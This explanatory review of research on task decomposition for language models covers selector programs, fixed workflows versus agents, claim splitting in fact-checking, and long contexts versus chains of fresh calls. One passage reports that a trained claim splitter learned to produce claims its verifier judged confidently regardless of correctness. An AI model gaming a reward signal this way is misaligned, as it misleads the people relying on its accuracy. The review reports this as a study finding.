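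As an invented example, suppose someone asks the editor to "make the details on Maya half transparent". One character in the scene has the label `#maya`, and small parts such as buttons have the label `.detail`. The finished command might be `$S("#maya .detail").opacity(0.5)`, and the work behind it divides like this:

| Part of the work | In the example | Who does it after the split |
|---|---|---|
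| Labeling the objects | `#maya` and `.detail` | A person, or a model if labels are missing |
| Finding the right parts | Every `.detail` object that belongs to `#maya` | The program |
| Choosing the operation | `opacity` | The program |
| Supplying a value the program can't determine | 0.5 | The model |

The program then applies the command to the parts it found. Without the split, the model has to work out both the parts and the operation, and it might choose another character's buttons or an operation the editor doesn't have.

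### Results for nine models

Gowda tested five subtasks with 88 items in total. The nine models ranged from a local one with 494 million parameters to a frontier model in Anthropic's Opus class:

| Measure | Without the split | With the split |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest model, all subtasks | 27% | 85% |
| Strongest model, all subtasks | 89% | 90% |
| Frontier models, choosing the operation | 95% to 100% | 86% |

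The smallest model with the program came close to the strongest model without it. It needed no extra training, and Gowda reports that it cost about a tenth as much to run. If the overall scores pool all 88 items, the strongest model gained only about one item from the program.

That small gain combines an improvement and a loss. Every model got better at finding the right parts, because the program can look up labels without missing any, but the frontier models got worse at choosing the operation. Their score of 86% corresponds to 19 of 22 items, down from 21 or 22 when they chose by themselves.

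When the program performed the exact steps, all nine models scored 86%. Gowda calls this "parity by construction" and presents it as the central result. The scores matched because a model can't affect the score for a step it doesn't perform, so the experiment measured how good the program's rule was. One model scored differently from the others on finding the right parts, which suggests that the model's reply still had some effect there.

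Gowda also restricted the models' output so that every reply had a valid form, though a valid command can still name the wrong object. The restriction improved results over a bare prompt but not over a prompt with more scaffolding, and larger models still did better than smaller ones.

### Who gains from a fixed rule

Moving a step into code replaces the model's success rate on that step with the program's. If the program is right 86% of the time, using it raises the success rate by 46 percentage points for a model that is right 40% of the time, but lowers it by 12 for a model that is right 98% of the time. The step's success rate stays at 86% however good the model is, so a developer who adopts a stronger model has to check whether the program still helps.

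Using the rule only where it fits could get around the ceiling. Gowda's method keeps the model as a fallback and has the program check its output. If the rule could detect the three requests it gets wrong and pass them to a model that is right 95% of the time, accuracy would rise from 86% to about 99%, or somewhat less if those requests are harder than average. In the test, accuracy stayed at 86% even with frontier models, so if there was a fallback, it did not correct those errors.

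A rule can fail without producing an error. If someone asks to hide an object and the program deletes it instead, the deletion succeeds, so no error message appears. An error message would appear only if the command were impossible to carry out, even when the program has misunderstood the request.

### What the method needs

Gowda gives three conditions for a split like this. An author must have named the objects, so that the program doesn't have to infer what `#maya` refers to. The program must also be able to list every object, so that it can check that it has found all of Maya's buttons. Every operation must either apply or fail without leaving the scene half changed.

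File systems, databases, web pages and version-control systems largely meet these conditions. Gowda does not claim that the method extends to generating images, musical phrasing or the voice of a piece of prose. It doesn't work on 3D scans without labels. Gowda compares it with 3D-LLM, an earlier system trained on more than 300,000 generated examples to connect language with unlabeled scenes.

The main drawback is that the program can't do anything until a person or a capable model supplies labels. Labeling was the one subtask that Gowda could not move into code, and stronger models remained better at it. Someone also has to write and maintain the program. For instance, a table of bone names for animating characters fails on a skeleton whose designer named the bones differently.

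### How far one test goes

Gowda is the study's only author and developed the selector software. The measurements cover a single domain, and each subtask has 9 to 22 items. With 9 items, one answer moves the score by 11 percentage points. Most of the frontier results come from a single run.

The large gain for the smallest model far exceeds that uncertainty. Repeated runs of two small models varied by at most five points on any subtask, and not at all on the steps the program had taken over. The loss for frontier models is less certain to generalize. The program presumably failed on the same three requests each time, so the identical losses come from gaps in one rule, not several independent failures. Another programmer might have written a rule that handled all 22 items.

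Gowda describes the same kind of split in physics setup, transferring recorded motion to new skeletons, and a family of web tools, but did not measure it separately in any of them. The web tools are also Gowda's own.

### Fixed workflows against free-running agents

In related work, other researchers have compared letting ordinary code decide the order of steps with letting the model decide. The most tightly controlled of these comparisons is *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (Lwin and Kumar, 2026). Three models translated programs from COBOL, an old business programming language, into Python, using the same prompts and tools in both versions.

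Accuracy on individual test cases was almost the same, at about 96% to 97% with fixed code and 96% with the model in control. With the model in control, 91% to 94% of programs passed every test, compared with 87% to 91% with fixed code, but it used up to 3.5 times as many tokens. So more programs failed under fixed code, but those that did failed a smaller share of their tests. Some of the test counts are odd, since the translations passed more tests than the original COBOL programs did. One of the two researchers is affiliated with Astrio, the company whose repository hosts the code.

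Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *HALO*, compared three setups on 52 tasks in designing tiny structures that control light. In the fixed workflow, the model filled in a design form once per round, and software checked the form and ran the simulation. A second setup kept the form but let the model decide what to do next. The third let the model write its own simulation code. The table shows success rates, averaged equally over three kinds of task:

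| Model | Fixed workflow | Agent with the form | Agent writing its own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1% | 11.6% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.5% | 37.0% | 33.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.0% | 49.8% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 65.4% | 65.6% | 68.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.1% | 68.9% | 79.8% |

The two older Gemini models did much worse when they had to manage the work themselves. Sonnet 4.6 did equally well with or without a fixed order of steps and improved only when it no longer had to use the form, so the form seems to have limited its performance. Writing code also introduced new kinds of failure. Of the 115 failures in that setup, 50 came mainly from programming errors or misplaced files, neither of which occurred in the fixed workflow. The fixed workflow was also the most token-efficient setup for every model.

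Zhang and colleagues ran each case only once. Each model also wrote the scripts that graded its own designs, so the differences between models may partly reflect how strict the grading was.

Phone agents show a similar pattern. *MAPLE* (2026) gives an agent explicit rules drawn from earlier experience. The rules helped lighter models, but frontier models gained little and sometimes did worse. According to the paper, this is because strong models recover from unclear screens by exploring, and the rules cut that exploration short.

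### Imposed tools and optional ones

*Embodied Agents Take Control* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a robot navigation study, separates the effect of a useful tool from that of a fixed procedure. Models followed written directions through simulated buildings. In the basic version, the model received camera images and chose when to step forward, turn or stop. The researchers then ran the same models inside two existing workflows, SmartWay and O2C-Nav, which determine when to call the model and how to use its answer.

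Claude Opus 5.5 completed 82.3% of the routes when it controlled the process, but 65% and 69% in the two workflows. Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 83.0% to 62% in both. GPT-5.5, a weaker model on this task, rose from 46.0% to 49% and 54%.

Both workflows also use software that suggests places to walk to, called waypoints. This software is a trained predictor and not a handwritten rule, but it similarly takes a decision away from the main model. Zhou and colleagues tested it separately, first as the only way to move and then as an option alongside ordinary steps and turns:

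| Model | Steps and turns only | Waypoints only | Both available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 5% | 43% | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49.0% | 59% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.7% | 70% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.3% | 83.7% | 85.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.0% | 81% | 83% |

GPT-5.5 completed 67% of the routes when it could move only by waypoints, far more than in either workflow. The waypoints therefore probably account for its gains in the workflows, and the rest of the fixed procedure seems to have held it back. The same comparison for Opus 5.5 also suggests this, since waypoints alone did not hurt its performance. However, the workflows differ from the basic agent in several ways. Each test also used only 100 routes, so differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance.

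Making the waypoints optional let Opus 5 use them where they helped and take ordinary steps elsewhere. Haiku 5.5 did better when it had to use them, perhaps because deciding when to use a tool is another step that a weaker model can get wrong.

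## Checking long claims piece by piece

Fact-checking systems often split a sentence or a whole answer into small factual claims and check each one against evidence. Errors in the split can go unnoticed and affect the verdict, because no method can confirm that the claims together mean the same as the original text as strictly as Lean confirms that a set of lemmas implies a theorem.

### One sentence, four claims

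*MiniCheck* (2024) gives an example from a summary of an interview. According to the summary, some airlines say that weather and labor problems are beyond their control, but experts disagree. In the interview, one speaker reports the airlines' position. The other accepts weather as an excuse but not labor problems. The sentence contains four claims:

| Smaller claim | Does the interview support it? |
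|---|---|
| Some airlines say weather is beyond their control. | Yes |
| Some airlines say labor problems are beyond their control. | Yes |
| Experts disagree about weather. | No |
| Experts disagree about labor problems. | Yes |

The sentence as a whole is therefore unsupported, and the split shows which part is wrong.

FActScore (2023), an influential early system, measures how accurate a model's writing is. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues explain in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) that it has a language model split each sentence into claims and reports the percentage that a source such as Wikipedia supports. This takes many checks. *MiniCheck* counts 26 to 41 claims in biographies of 110 to 150 words, so comparing each claim with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks per biography. SAFE (2024) also splits long answers into single facts, but it searches Google for evidence on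 each one, as Tran, Mai and Le describe in *CREDENCE* (2026).

### Combining the verdicts

FActScore can report a percentage, but a system that has to accept or reject the whole sentence needs a rule for combining the verdicts. Suppose a verifier scores the four airline claims 0.95, 0.95, 0.10 and 0.90, where 1 means fully supported:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Percentage of claims that pass | 75% |
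| Majority of claims must pass | Supported |
| Every claim must pass | Unsupported |
| Harmonic mean must exceed 0.5 | 0.30, so unsupported |

One false claim makes a sentence false, so the sentence should pass only if every claim passes, not just a majority. However, this requirement increases false alarms. By the product rule, a verifier that passes 95% of true claims will pass all four claims in a true sentence only 81% of the time.

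The rule catches few additional false sentences. If the same verifier rejects 80% of false claims, it would reject 83% of sentences with one false claim and three true ones, and the extra three points come from rejecting true claims by mistake. If the verifier had the same 95% and 80% rates on whole sentences, splitting would make its results worse.

*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) combines claim scores using their harmonic mean, the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals, because a rule based on the lowest score is sensitive to a single verifier error. When three of a sentence's four claims score 0.95, the sentence fails only if the fourth scores below about 0.21, so one doubtful score is not enough to reject it.

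### Little gain for good verifiers

*MiniCheck* tested splitting claims into single facts on ten datasets, one of which already consisted of single facts. Claims in the others typically contained two to four facts, and a claim passed only if every fact did. The paper reported balanced accuracy, the average of a verifier's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported ones, so guessing scores 50%.

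GPT-4 scored 75.3% on the original claims and 75.6% on the split ones. Of seven smaller models built for fact-checking, four gained between 0.1 and 1.2 points and three lost between 1.4 and 3.3. Running GPT-4 on the whole test set cost $107 without splitting and $212 with it, and the paper estimates that splitting generally multiplies time and cost by two to four. The paper advises against splitting for this kind of check until it clearly improves accuracy.

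The paper's own best verifier was among those that did worse. It had learned from its training data to consider every fact in a sentence, so it may already have been doing much of what the split was meant to do.

Hu and colleagues looked for the conditions under which splitting hurts. They had GPT-4o-mini split texts using instructions from three earlier systems, searched for evidence on each piece, and combined the verifier's scores with the harmonic mean. VeriScore's instructions ask only for claims that someone could verify and produced the fewest pieces. FActScore's ask for the smallest possible facts and produced the most. The table shows balanced accuracy on single claims from Wikipedia and on longer answers by ChatGPT:

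| Text and verifier | No split | VeriScore | WiCE | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims, AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Wikipedia claims, MiniCheck-7B | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck-7B | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

On the Wikipedia claims, splitting helped only AlignScore, which did little better than guessing. MiniCheck-7B lost up to nine points on these short claims but gained about two on the longer answers when they were split by either of the two coarser methods. FActScore's instructions split each answer into 8.7 pieces on average, compared with about five for the others, and lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by more than seven points.

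Hu and colleagues explain this as a tradeoff. Smaller claims are easier to check, but each additional piece requires another search and adds another chance of a bad split. A weak verifier gains enough from the easier claims to make up for this, while a strong one has less to gain.

### What goes wrong in the split

To find the causes, they read cases where the verifier was right about the whole text but wrong after the split. Some splits left out information or changed its meaning. Others produced vague claims or broke simple facts into redundant ones.

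Splitting a claim can easily remove small qualifiers. In examples from Tran and colleagues, FActScore's instructions led a model to drop the number from "1,000 years" in a claim about the climate. In another claim, people "said they thought" something, but after splitting, this became that they believed it. A verifier can judge the new claim correctly and still give the wrong verdict on the original.

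A piece can also depend on its neighbors for its meaning. Hu and colleagues split a text about the Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft, and what its success would depend on. One resulting claim was "One factor is its performance in combat situations." A verifier that receives only this claim cannot tell which aircraft it concerns or what the factor affects.

Splitting a sentence into separate claims can lose the connection between them, which is sometimes the main point. Tran and colleagues discuss a sentence stating that a website went offline because a database crashed at 09:18. They split it into two claims, that the database crashed at 09:18 and that the website went offline. Both could be true even if the crash did not cause the outage, so checking each claim separately would miss the error.

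Adding context does not always improve the verdicts, however. *MiniCheck* also tested having GPT-4 rewrite whole sentences so that they made sense on their own. The rewriting changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset, but none of the eight verifiers became more accurate. The paper suggests that models can often guess the missing context, especially when the evidence is about the same subject.

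### The score depends on the splitter

A bad split can also distort a measure of a model's accuracy. Suppose a model writes that Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher and food critic. The sentence scores 50% when split into four claims, because Babbage was neither French nor a food critic. A splitter that returned only "Charles Babbage was a mathematician" would raise the score to 100%.

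Wanner and colleagues measured this effect on 6,000 biographies that 12 models had written about the same 500 people. They varied the splitter and kept the biographies and the verifier the same. The average FActScore ranged from 24.1% to 35.3%, and the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20 to 44.

Most of that range comes from one unusual splitter, which extracted phrases from a grammatical analysis and had a model turn them into sentences. It produced claims such as "Rights are civil", and only 86% of its claims followed from the original text. The other splitters gave average scores between 33.0% and 35.3%. The choice of splitter can also change which model scores highest. With FActScore's own instructions, GPT-4's biographies scored 55.9% and ChatGPT's 52.2%. With the grammar-based splitter, GPT-4 scored 35.6%, slightly below ChatGPT's 36.8%.

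Wanner and colleagues recommend checking every piece against the original sentence and discarding any that the sentence does not support. This check removes invented claims, which would otherwise count against the model that wrote the biography. It raised nearly all the scores, but the averages still ranged from 27.6% to 38.0%, so invented claims explain only a small part of the disagreement. The check also cannot restore claims that the splitter left out.

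There may be no single correct way to split a sentence into claims. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators disagreed on the number of claims in 66 of 277 sentences. ChatGPT produced more claims than the annotators for 48 of those sentences and fewer for the other 18.

### Evidence for each piece

Splitting can also help a system find evidence, because a search for one fact is more specific than a search for several. *QuanTemp* (2024), a benchmark of claims about numbers, found that turning claims into separate questions improved the verdicts, especially for claims that were partly right and partly wrong. The paper attributes the gain to better evidence for those claims. *MiniCheck* supplied the evidence in advance, so its results don't measure this benefit. The *MiniCheck* paper notes that splitting may still be necessary for the search.

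*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of splitting a claim from the effect of the evidence supplied with it. The researchers collected 399 complex rumors posted on Twitter during breaking news and split them into 1,169 smaller claims. Annotators marked the sentences in news articles that supported or contradicted each smaller claim. The researchers then gave the reasoning model Qwen3-14B all the pieces of a rumor in one prompt, with each piece followed either by its own evidence or by the full evidence for the rumor.

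Splitting claims improved the verdicts significantly only when each piece had its own evidence. Giving every piece all the evidence did not help and often made the verdicts worse, including on two other datasets, one about COVID-19. This may explain some of the conflicting results on splitting, because earlier studies differed in how they matched evidence to claims. But people selected the evidence by hand, so splitting would probably help less if the evidence were found automatically.

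The experiment also tested how errors in the verdicts on the pieces affect the final verdict. Wrongly marking a piece "unverified" did much less damage than wrongly marking it true or false. A verifier that marks a piece "unverified" when uncertain is therefore safer in such a system than one that always answers true or false.

### Matching the size to the verifier

If pieces can be too large or too small, a system could look for the size that suits its verifier. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, measure size as

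atomicity = log<sub>2</sub>(number of facts in the claim)

A claim with one fact has an atomicity of 0, and a claim with four has an atomicity of 2. The researchers found that, with retrieved passages as evidence, Llama-3-8B was most confident about claims with one fact, while a small T5 model trained for fact-checking was most confident about claims with four.

They then trained a small program to decide, for each claim, whether a language model should split it in two again. The reward was the change in the verifier's confidence, where confidence is the difference between the probabilities it gives to "true" and "false". Confidence can be computed without knowing the correct answers, and in their tests it correlated with accuracy at 0.88.

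For claims with two or four facts, the trained program raised the verifier's confidence by an average of 0.07 compared with four fixed ways of splitting. Accuracy also rose by an average of 12 percentage points on claims from Perplexity, an AI search engine, but mostly fell on claims from ChatGPT. With Llama-3-8B and retrieved passages, accuracy on ChatGPT's four-fact claims was 84.4% with FActScore's instructions and 65.2% with the trained program, even though the verifier was slightly more confident with the program.

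The program had learned to produce claims that the verifier judged with high confidence, whether or not its judgments were correct. The researchers acknowledge this risk and attribute it to the verifier's limits, which had more trouble checking ChatGPT's claims. They compared their method only with other ways of splitting claims, so the experiment does not show that splitting was better than checking the whole claim.

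*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) also trains a splitter to suit its verifier. Tran and colleagues report that the method improved macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights each type of verdict equally, by up to 6.24 points. In some of the remaining errors, the splitter left a claim with several parts whole, and the verifier accepted it on evidence for only some of those parts.

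### Testing the split itself

Another remedy is to test the split before checking any facts. Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, scores it in three ways. Completeness measures whether the pieces together cover the original claim, and correctness is the share of pieces that follow from it. The third score, semantic entropy, groups pieces that overlap in meaning and rewards having many distinct groups:

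*H* = −Σ *P*(*C*) log *P*(*C*)

Here *P*(*C*) is the share of pieces in group *C*. A splitter that returns the claim unchanged gets the maximum score for completeness and correctness but zero for entropy.

Huang used the three scores as rewards to train a splitter with 780 million parameters. It scored 98.96% on correctness, ahead of the much larger Qwen3-32B at 94.77%. But when Huang used it to split claims for fact-checking on the datasets from *MiniCheck*, all seven specialized verifiers did worse than they had on whole claims, by 0.1 to 6.6 points.

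Huang blames the loss on the rule that every piece must pass. The rule may explain part of it, but all seven verifiers also did worse than they had with GPT-4's splits, where the same rule applied. A split can therefore score well on these tests and still be less useful for checking facts.

Tran and colleagues use more specific tests. Their software, CREDENCE, checks for pieces that still contain two statements, for duplicates, and for missing names, dates and numbers. It repairs what it can with fixed rules, then prompts the model once to correct any remaining problems. On 1,000 news items, Gemini 2.5 Flash's splits kept an average of 84.4% of these details before the repairs and 99.8% after. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, the share rose from 83.3% to 88.4%. On another dataset, about 4% of the model's own corrections introduced new compound claims. The tests also miss some omissions. The split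 of the database sentence drops the word "because" but still passes, since it keeps the only time the sentence mentions.

They also measured the effect on fact-checking. Qwen3-8B did the splitting, and a version of it trained for fact-checking gave the verdicts:

| Dataset | No split | FActScore's instructions | CREDENCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (Wikipedia) | 89.8% | 80.9% | 90.0% |
| PubHealth (health news) | 68.8% | 68.6% | 69.9% |
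| LIAR-PLUS (politics) | 51.1% | 58.3% | 67.0% |
| SciFact (science) | 54.1% | 75.4% | 79.9% |
| CovidFact (COVID-19) | 69.1% | 49.4% | 71.2% |

The two splits used the same model, but their accuracy differed by almost 22 points on CovidFact. CREDENCE also did better than not splitting claims on all five datasets, although it gained only 0.2 points on FEVER, where most claims are already simple.

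The large gain on SciFact is harder to interpret, because the paper gives two rules for combining verdicts. One takes the majority verdict, and the other rejects a claim if the evidence refutes any of its pieces. In the paper's main example, the evidence supports two pieces of a claim about a gene variant and refutes the third, so only the second rule gives the correct verdict.

That rule favors the answer "refuted". Always giving that answer would have scored 66% on the SciFact claims, compared with 54.1% without a split. The paper reports that only 12% of the claims used a conjunction to join separate statements, yet accuracy rose by 26 points. The combining rule may therefore account for part of the improvement, and it could lower accuracy on a dataset where most claims are true.

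## One long context against a chain of fresh ones

A developer can run a long job in one growing context or pass it along a chain of fresh ones. The results of two 2026 studies seem to conflict on which is better. A third study, by Anchan and Sen, gives a possible explanation for both results.

### Equal budgets for reasoning

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares the two approaches under the same total limit on reasoning tokens. A single call could use the whole limit, while a split system had to divide it among its calls. Prompts and final answers did not count toward it.

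The questions were multi-hop, meaning that each required several linked facts, such as who directed a film and where that person was born. In the main split system, one call planned the steps, a separate call carried out each step, and a last call combined the results. Each step call received the question, the plan and the earlier outputs, but not the reasoning behind those outputs. The researchers also tested four other designs, including a debate in which two calls criticized each other's answers.

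The table shows accuracy averaged over four models and two sets of questions:

| Limit on reasoning tokens | One call | Chain of steps | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

With a limit of 100 tokens, the single call could hardly reason. From 500 tokens upward, it had the highest average of all the designs. Debate nearly caught up at 10,000 tokens, but it used more of the tokens it was allowed. On the harder set of questions, Qwen3-30B used an average of 1,462 reasoning tokens in one call and 4,465 in a debate, and the debate was less accurate. But Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with debate on the same questions, scoring 45.8% compared with 42.8% for one call.

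The control was looser for the Gemini models because Google's service treats the limit as a guide. At a limit of 10,000, it reported 1,687 reasoning tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the reasoning it returned was about 359 tokens long. The results for the open models are therefore easier to interpret. In another test with no limit, Gemini 3 Pro Preview did about equally well with one call (49.1%) and with the chain (48.9%).

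The two designs also failed on different questions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single call alone was right on 124 of 1,175 questions, and the chain alone was right on 72. The chain's reasoning covered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single call's. This sometimes turned up an answer the single call had missed, but more often the chain drifted away from the question. In 23 cases, the chain's reasoning included the right answer but its final answer did not.

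### Why a message cannot add information

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect the single call to win. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything in the single call's context, and *M* the messages that a split system produces from *C*. A theorem called the data processing inequality then gives

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The messages can't contain more information about the answer than the context they came from.

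The same conclusion follows from an imitation argument. Suppose some rule predicts the answer from the messages. Anyone with the full context could write the same messages, apply the same rule, and be right just as often. The best prediction from the full context is therefore at least as accurate as the best prediction from the messages.

This argument assumes that the model makes the best possible use of its context. A real model may overlook a fact in a long record but find it easily in a short summary, even though the summary contains less information. The argument also applies only to messages produced from the same context. If one of the calls runs a search or a proof checker, it brings in information that the single call did not have.

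### What happened when they damaged the reasoning

Tran and Kiela expected the split system to become competitive if the single call had trouble using its context. To test this, they had Qwen3-30B reason for up to 1,000 tokens, replaced some of the reasoning with random tokens, and then had the model answer:

| Share of reasoning replaced | One call | Chain of steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 22.9% |
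| 30% | 24.3% | 21.7% |
| 50% | 23.1% | 22.3% |
| 70% | 20.0% | 22.5% |

The order reversed at 70%. Blanking out 70% of the words instead also reversed it, by about one percentage point, but deleting 70% of the words or inserting up to 30 irrelevant sentences did not.

At 70% replacement, the single call scored the same as it had with a limit of 100 reasoning tokens, so the damaged reasoning helped very little. The chain lost almost nothing, perhaps because each call wrote a short output after reasoning, which the next call could use. The question stayed intact throughout. The experiment shows that a chain can withstand badly damaged reasoning, but it doesn't measure the effect of context length alone.

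### Six automated frameworks and one expert design

Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, tested six frameworks that design multi-agent systems automatically. They compared these with self-consistency, using five votes per question. The table shows GPT-5's results with the most accurate framework for each task, along with the total cost:

| Task | Self-consistency | Best framework |
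|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 87.4% ($46) | 87.0% ($39) |
| Very hard mathematics | 33.9% ($116) | 38.2% ($1,288) |
| Fixing software bugs | 57.1% ($286) | 56.0% ($227) |
| Research across many documents | 83.9% ($67) | 81.6% ($126) |

Self-consistency led on three of the four tasks, even though choosing the best of six frameworks after seeing the results favors the frameworks. Other frameworks cost far more without doing better, including one that scored 85.2% on the science questions for $832. Mathematics was an exception, where another framework reached 37.6% for only $147.

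Many of the automated designs hardly split anything. Of 14 workflows produced by the AFlow framework, seven just repeated one prompt three times and combined the answers. In DyLAN, which gives calls different expert roles, the answers from GPT-5's calls agreed immediately in more than 90% of cases. These results are evidence against the automated design methods of the time, and only indirectly against splitting.

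Jwalapuram and colleagues therefore built a task that should suit a split. Each problem contains tables of share prices for several companies over 30 days, some of them irrelevant, and a list of trades by two to six investors. The model has to work out when each investor could have reached a profit target and who could have reached it first. In one example, the answer is George, who had to have bought his Nvidia shares for $189.67 or less, which was possible from December 29. Michael needed $181.82 or less, which was possible only from January 20, and Kevin could not reach the target on any date.

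The researchers also designed a split by hand. One call reads the names, targets and rules. For each investor, further calls find the relevant trades and prices, and others calculate the required price from those extracts alone. Ordinary Python code runs the investors in parallel, passes results between calls and picks the winner:

| Model | Self-consistency | Expert design |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.1% ($170) | 22.6% ($245) |
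| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1% ($15) | 36.1% ($5) |
| GPT-5 | 57.0% ($478) | 96.5% ($555) |

GPT-5 went from solving just over half of the problems to solving nearly all of them, at 16% higher cost. GPT-4o did not improve, because it kept making mistakes in finding prices and calculating even when each call did only one of these tasks.

Shorter contexts may be one reason GPT-5 improved, but the expert design also gave each call a simpler instruction and moved the final comparison into code. The length of the original prompts is also uncertain. The study estimates an average of 4,281 tokens from word counts, but elsewhere describes the price data as more than 50,000 tokens. If the lower figure is right, something other than length probably caused GPT-5's poor results on the original prompts.

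### Equal calls are not equal tokens

Giving two designs the same number of calls only roughly equalizes their computation. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a set of 398 research-level proof challenges in theoretical computer science, compared several designs with equal numbers of calls, using GPT-5.5. A design that split the proofs solved 77 challenges in one run, and a design that used its calls to discuss the whole problem solved 60.

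However, the split design generated about 3.9 million tokens per challenge, compared with 1.0 million for the design without a split, and read more than twice as much input. Five runs without a split solved 84 challenges between them and would generate about 5 million tokens per challenge. More attempts without a split might therefore provide much of the split's advantage for a similar number of generated tokens, although five runs would also read about 60 million input tokens, compared with 27 million for one split run.

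### How accuracy falls over a long run

The information-loss argument fails if models get worse as their context grows, and the experiments by Sinha and colleagues show how quickly this can happen. In their running-total task, all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first addition, but within 15 turns the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. The models did not write out their reasoning in these runs.

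Larger models were better at handling length itself. When the earlier turns contained no errors, open models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect after 100 turns. Reasoning models could also do far more in a single turn. GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Assuming any single error makes the total wrong, GPT-5 makes about one error in 10,000 additions, so it would gain almost nothing from splitting a 20-step sum.

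The loss also depends on what counts as a failure. Anchan and Sen gave the small open model gpt-oss-20b the same 100 arithmetic problems after different amounts of irrelevant prose. The share of wrong answers stayed between 3.5% and 6% up to 63,000 tokens. But instructions at the top of the prompt also asked for a final line in a fixed format. The model always included this line when the prompts were shortest, but omitted it from 25.5% of answers to the longest prompts.

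The number was right in 47 of those 51 answers, but software that reads only the final line would have rejected them all. Anchan and Sen expect that repeating the instruction next to the question, which is much simpler than splitting the task, would prevent most of these failures.

### The two costs

Anchan and Sen base their explanation on two losses of reliability. The attention tax is what a step loses because its context is fuller than a fresh call's would be. The handoff tax is what a call loses because it starts from a summary instead of the full record, after allowing for the difference in length.

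They measure both costs in units that can be added up. If a step fails with probability ε, its loss is

*g* = −ln(1 − ε)

Multiplying the success rates of several steps is the same as adding their losses. When failures are rare, the loss is close to the failure rate, so a loss of 0.02 means about 2% of attempts fail.

Their example is an agent that goes through a ledger one transaction at a time. The instructions take 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a note handed to a fresh call takes 300. They assume that a step's loss rises steadily with the number of tokens in its context, *c*:

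*g*(*c*) = 0.002 + 0.000005*c*

Each handoff adds a further loss of 0.02. They chose these values to be plausible and did not measure them.

### When the ledger is long enough to split

If every transaction gets its own fresh call, each call after the first has 1,700 tokens in its context and fails about 1% of the time, not counting handoff failures. With a single context, the failure rate reaches 5% by transaction 22 and 19% by transaction 100.

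At transaction *t*, the single context contains 400(*t* − 1) − 300 more tokens than a fresh one. Multiplying this by 0.000005 gives the attention tax:

*a*<sub>*t*</sub> = 0.002(*t* − 1) − 0.0015

This exceeds the handoff cost of 0.02 from transaction 12 onward. The ten handoffs before that each cost more than they save, so the chain first has to make up for them. Adding up the taxes for a ledger of *L* transactions and subtracting the handoffs gives the chain's total advantage:

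*D*(*L*) = (*L* − 1)(0.001*L* − 0.0015 − 0.02)

The chain's advantage is positive when *L* is above 21.5, so one context is better for up to 21 transactions and the chain is better from 22. At the crossover, both succeed about 52% of the time.

In general, the crossover is the first whole number above

2(*h* + λ*s*) / (λ*k*)

where *h* is the cost of a handoff, λ the added loss per token of context, *s* the length of the note and *k* the number of tokens each transaction adds. If a handoff cost 0.05 instead of 0.02, the crossover would move from 22 to 52 transactions. If accuracy did not depend on the length of the context at all, λ would be zero and there would be no crossover, because every handoff would be a pure loss. This is the situation that Tran and Kiela's argument assumes.

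### How many transactions each call should handle

A fresh call for every transaction pays for far too many handoffs. If each call handles *m* transactions, the handoff cost per transaction falls to *h*/*m*. But the context also fills up within each call, which adds about λ*km*/2 per transaction. For a long ledger, the sum of the two is lowest at

*m*\* = √(2*h* / (λ*k*)) = √(0.04 / 0.002) ≈ 4.5

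The formula has the same square-root form as Young's rule for how often a computer should save its state, with the handoff in place of the save. For a ledger of 100 transactions, the model gives these results:

| Transactions per call | Handoffs | Chance that the whole ledger is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 49 | 11.9% |
| 4 | 24 | 16.1% |
| 5 | 19 | 16.2% |
| 10 | 9 | 12.1% |
| 20 | 4 | 5.0% |
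| 100 | 0 | 0.002% |

Four or five transactions per call work about equally well, and more than three times as well as one. Choosing a good size also lowers the crossover, which is 22 only for a chain with one transaction per call. With a single handoff in the middle, splitting already helps for a ledger of eight transactions. The last four each have 1,300 fewer tokens in their context, for a total gain of 0.026 against a loss of 0.02 from the handoff.

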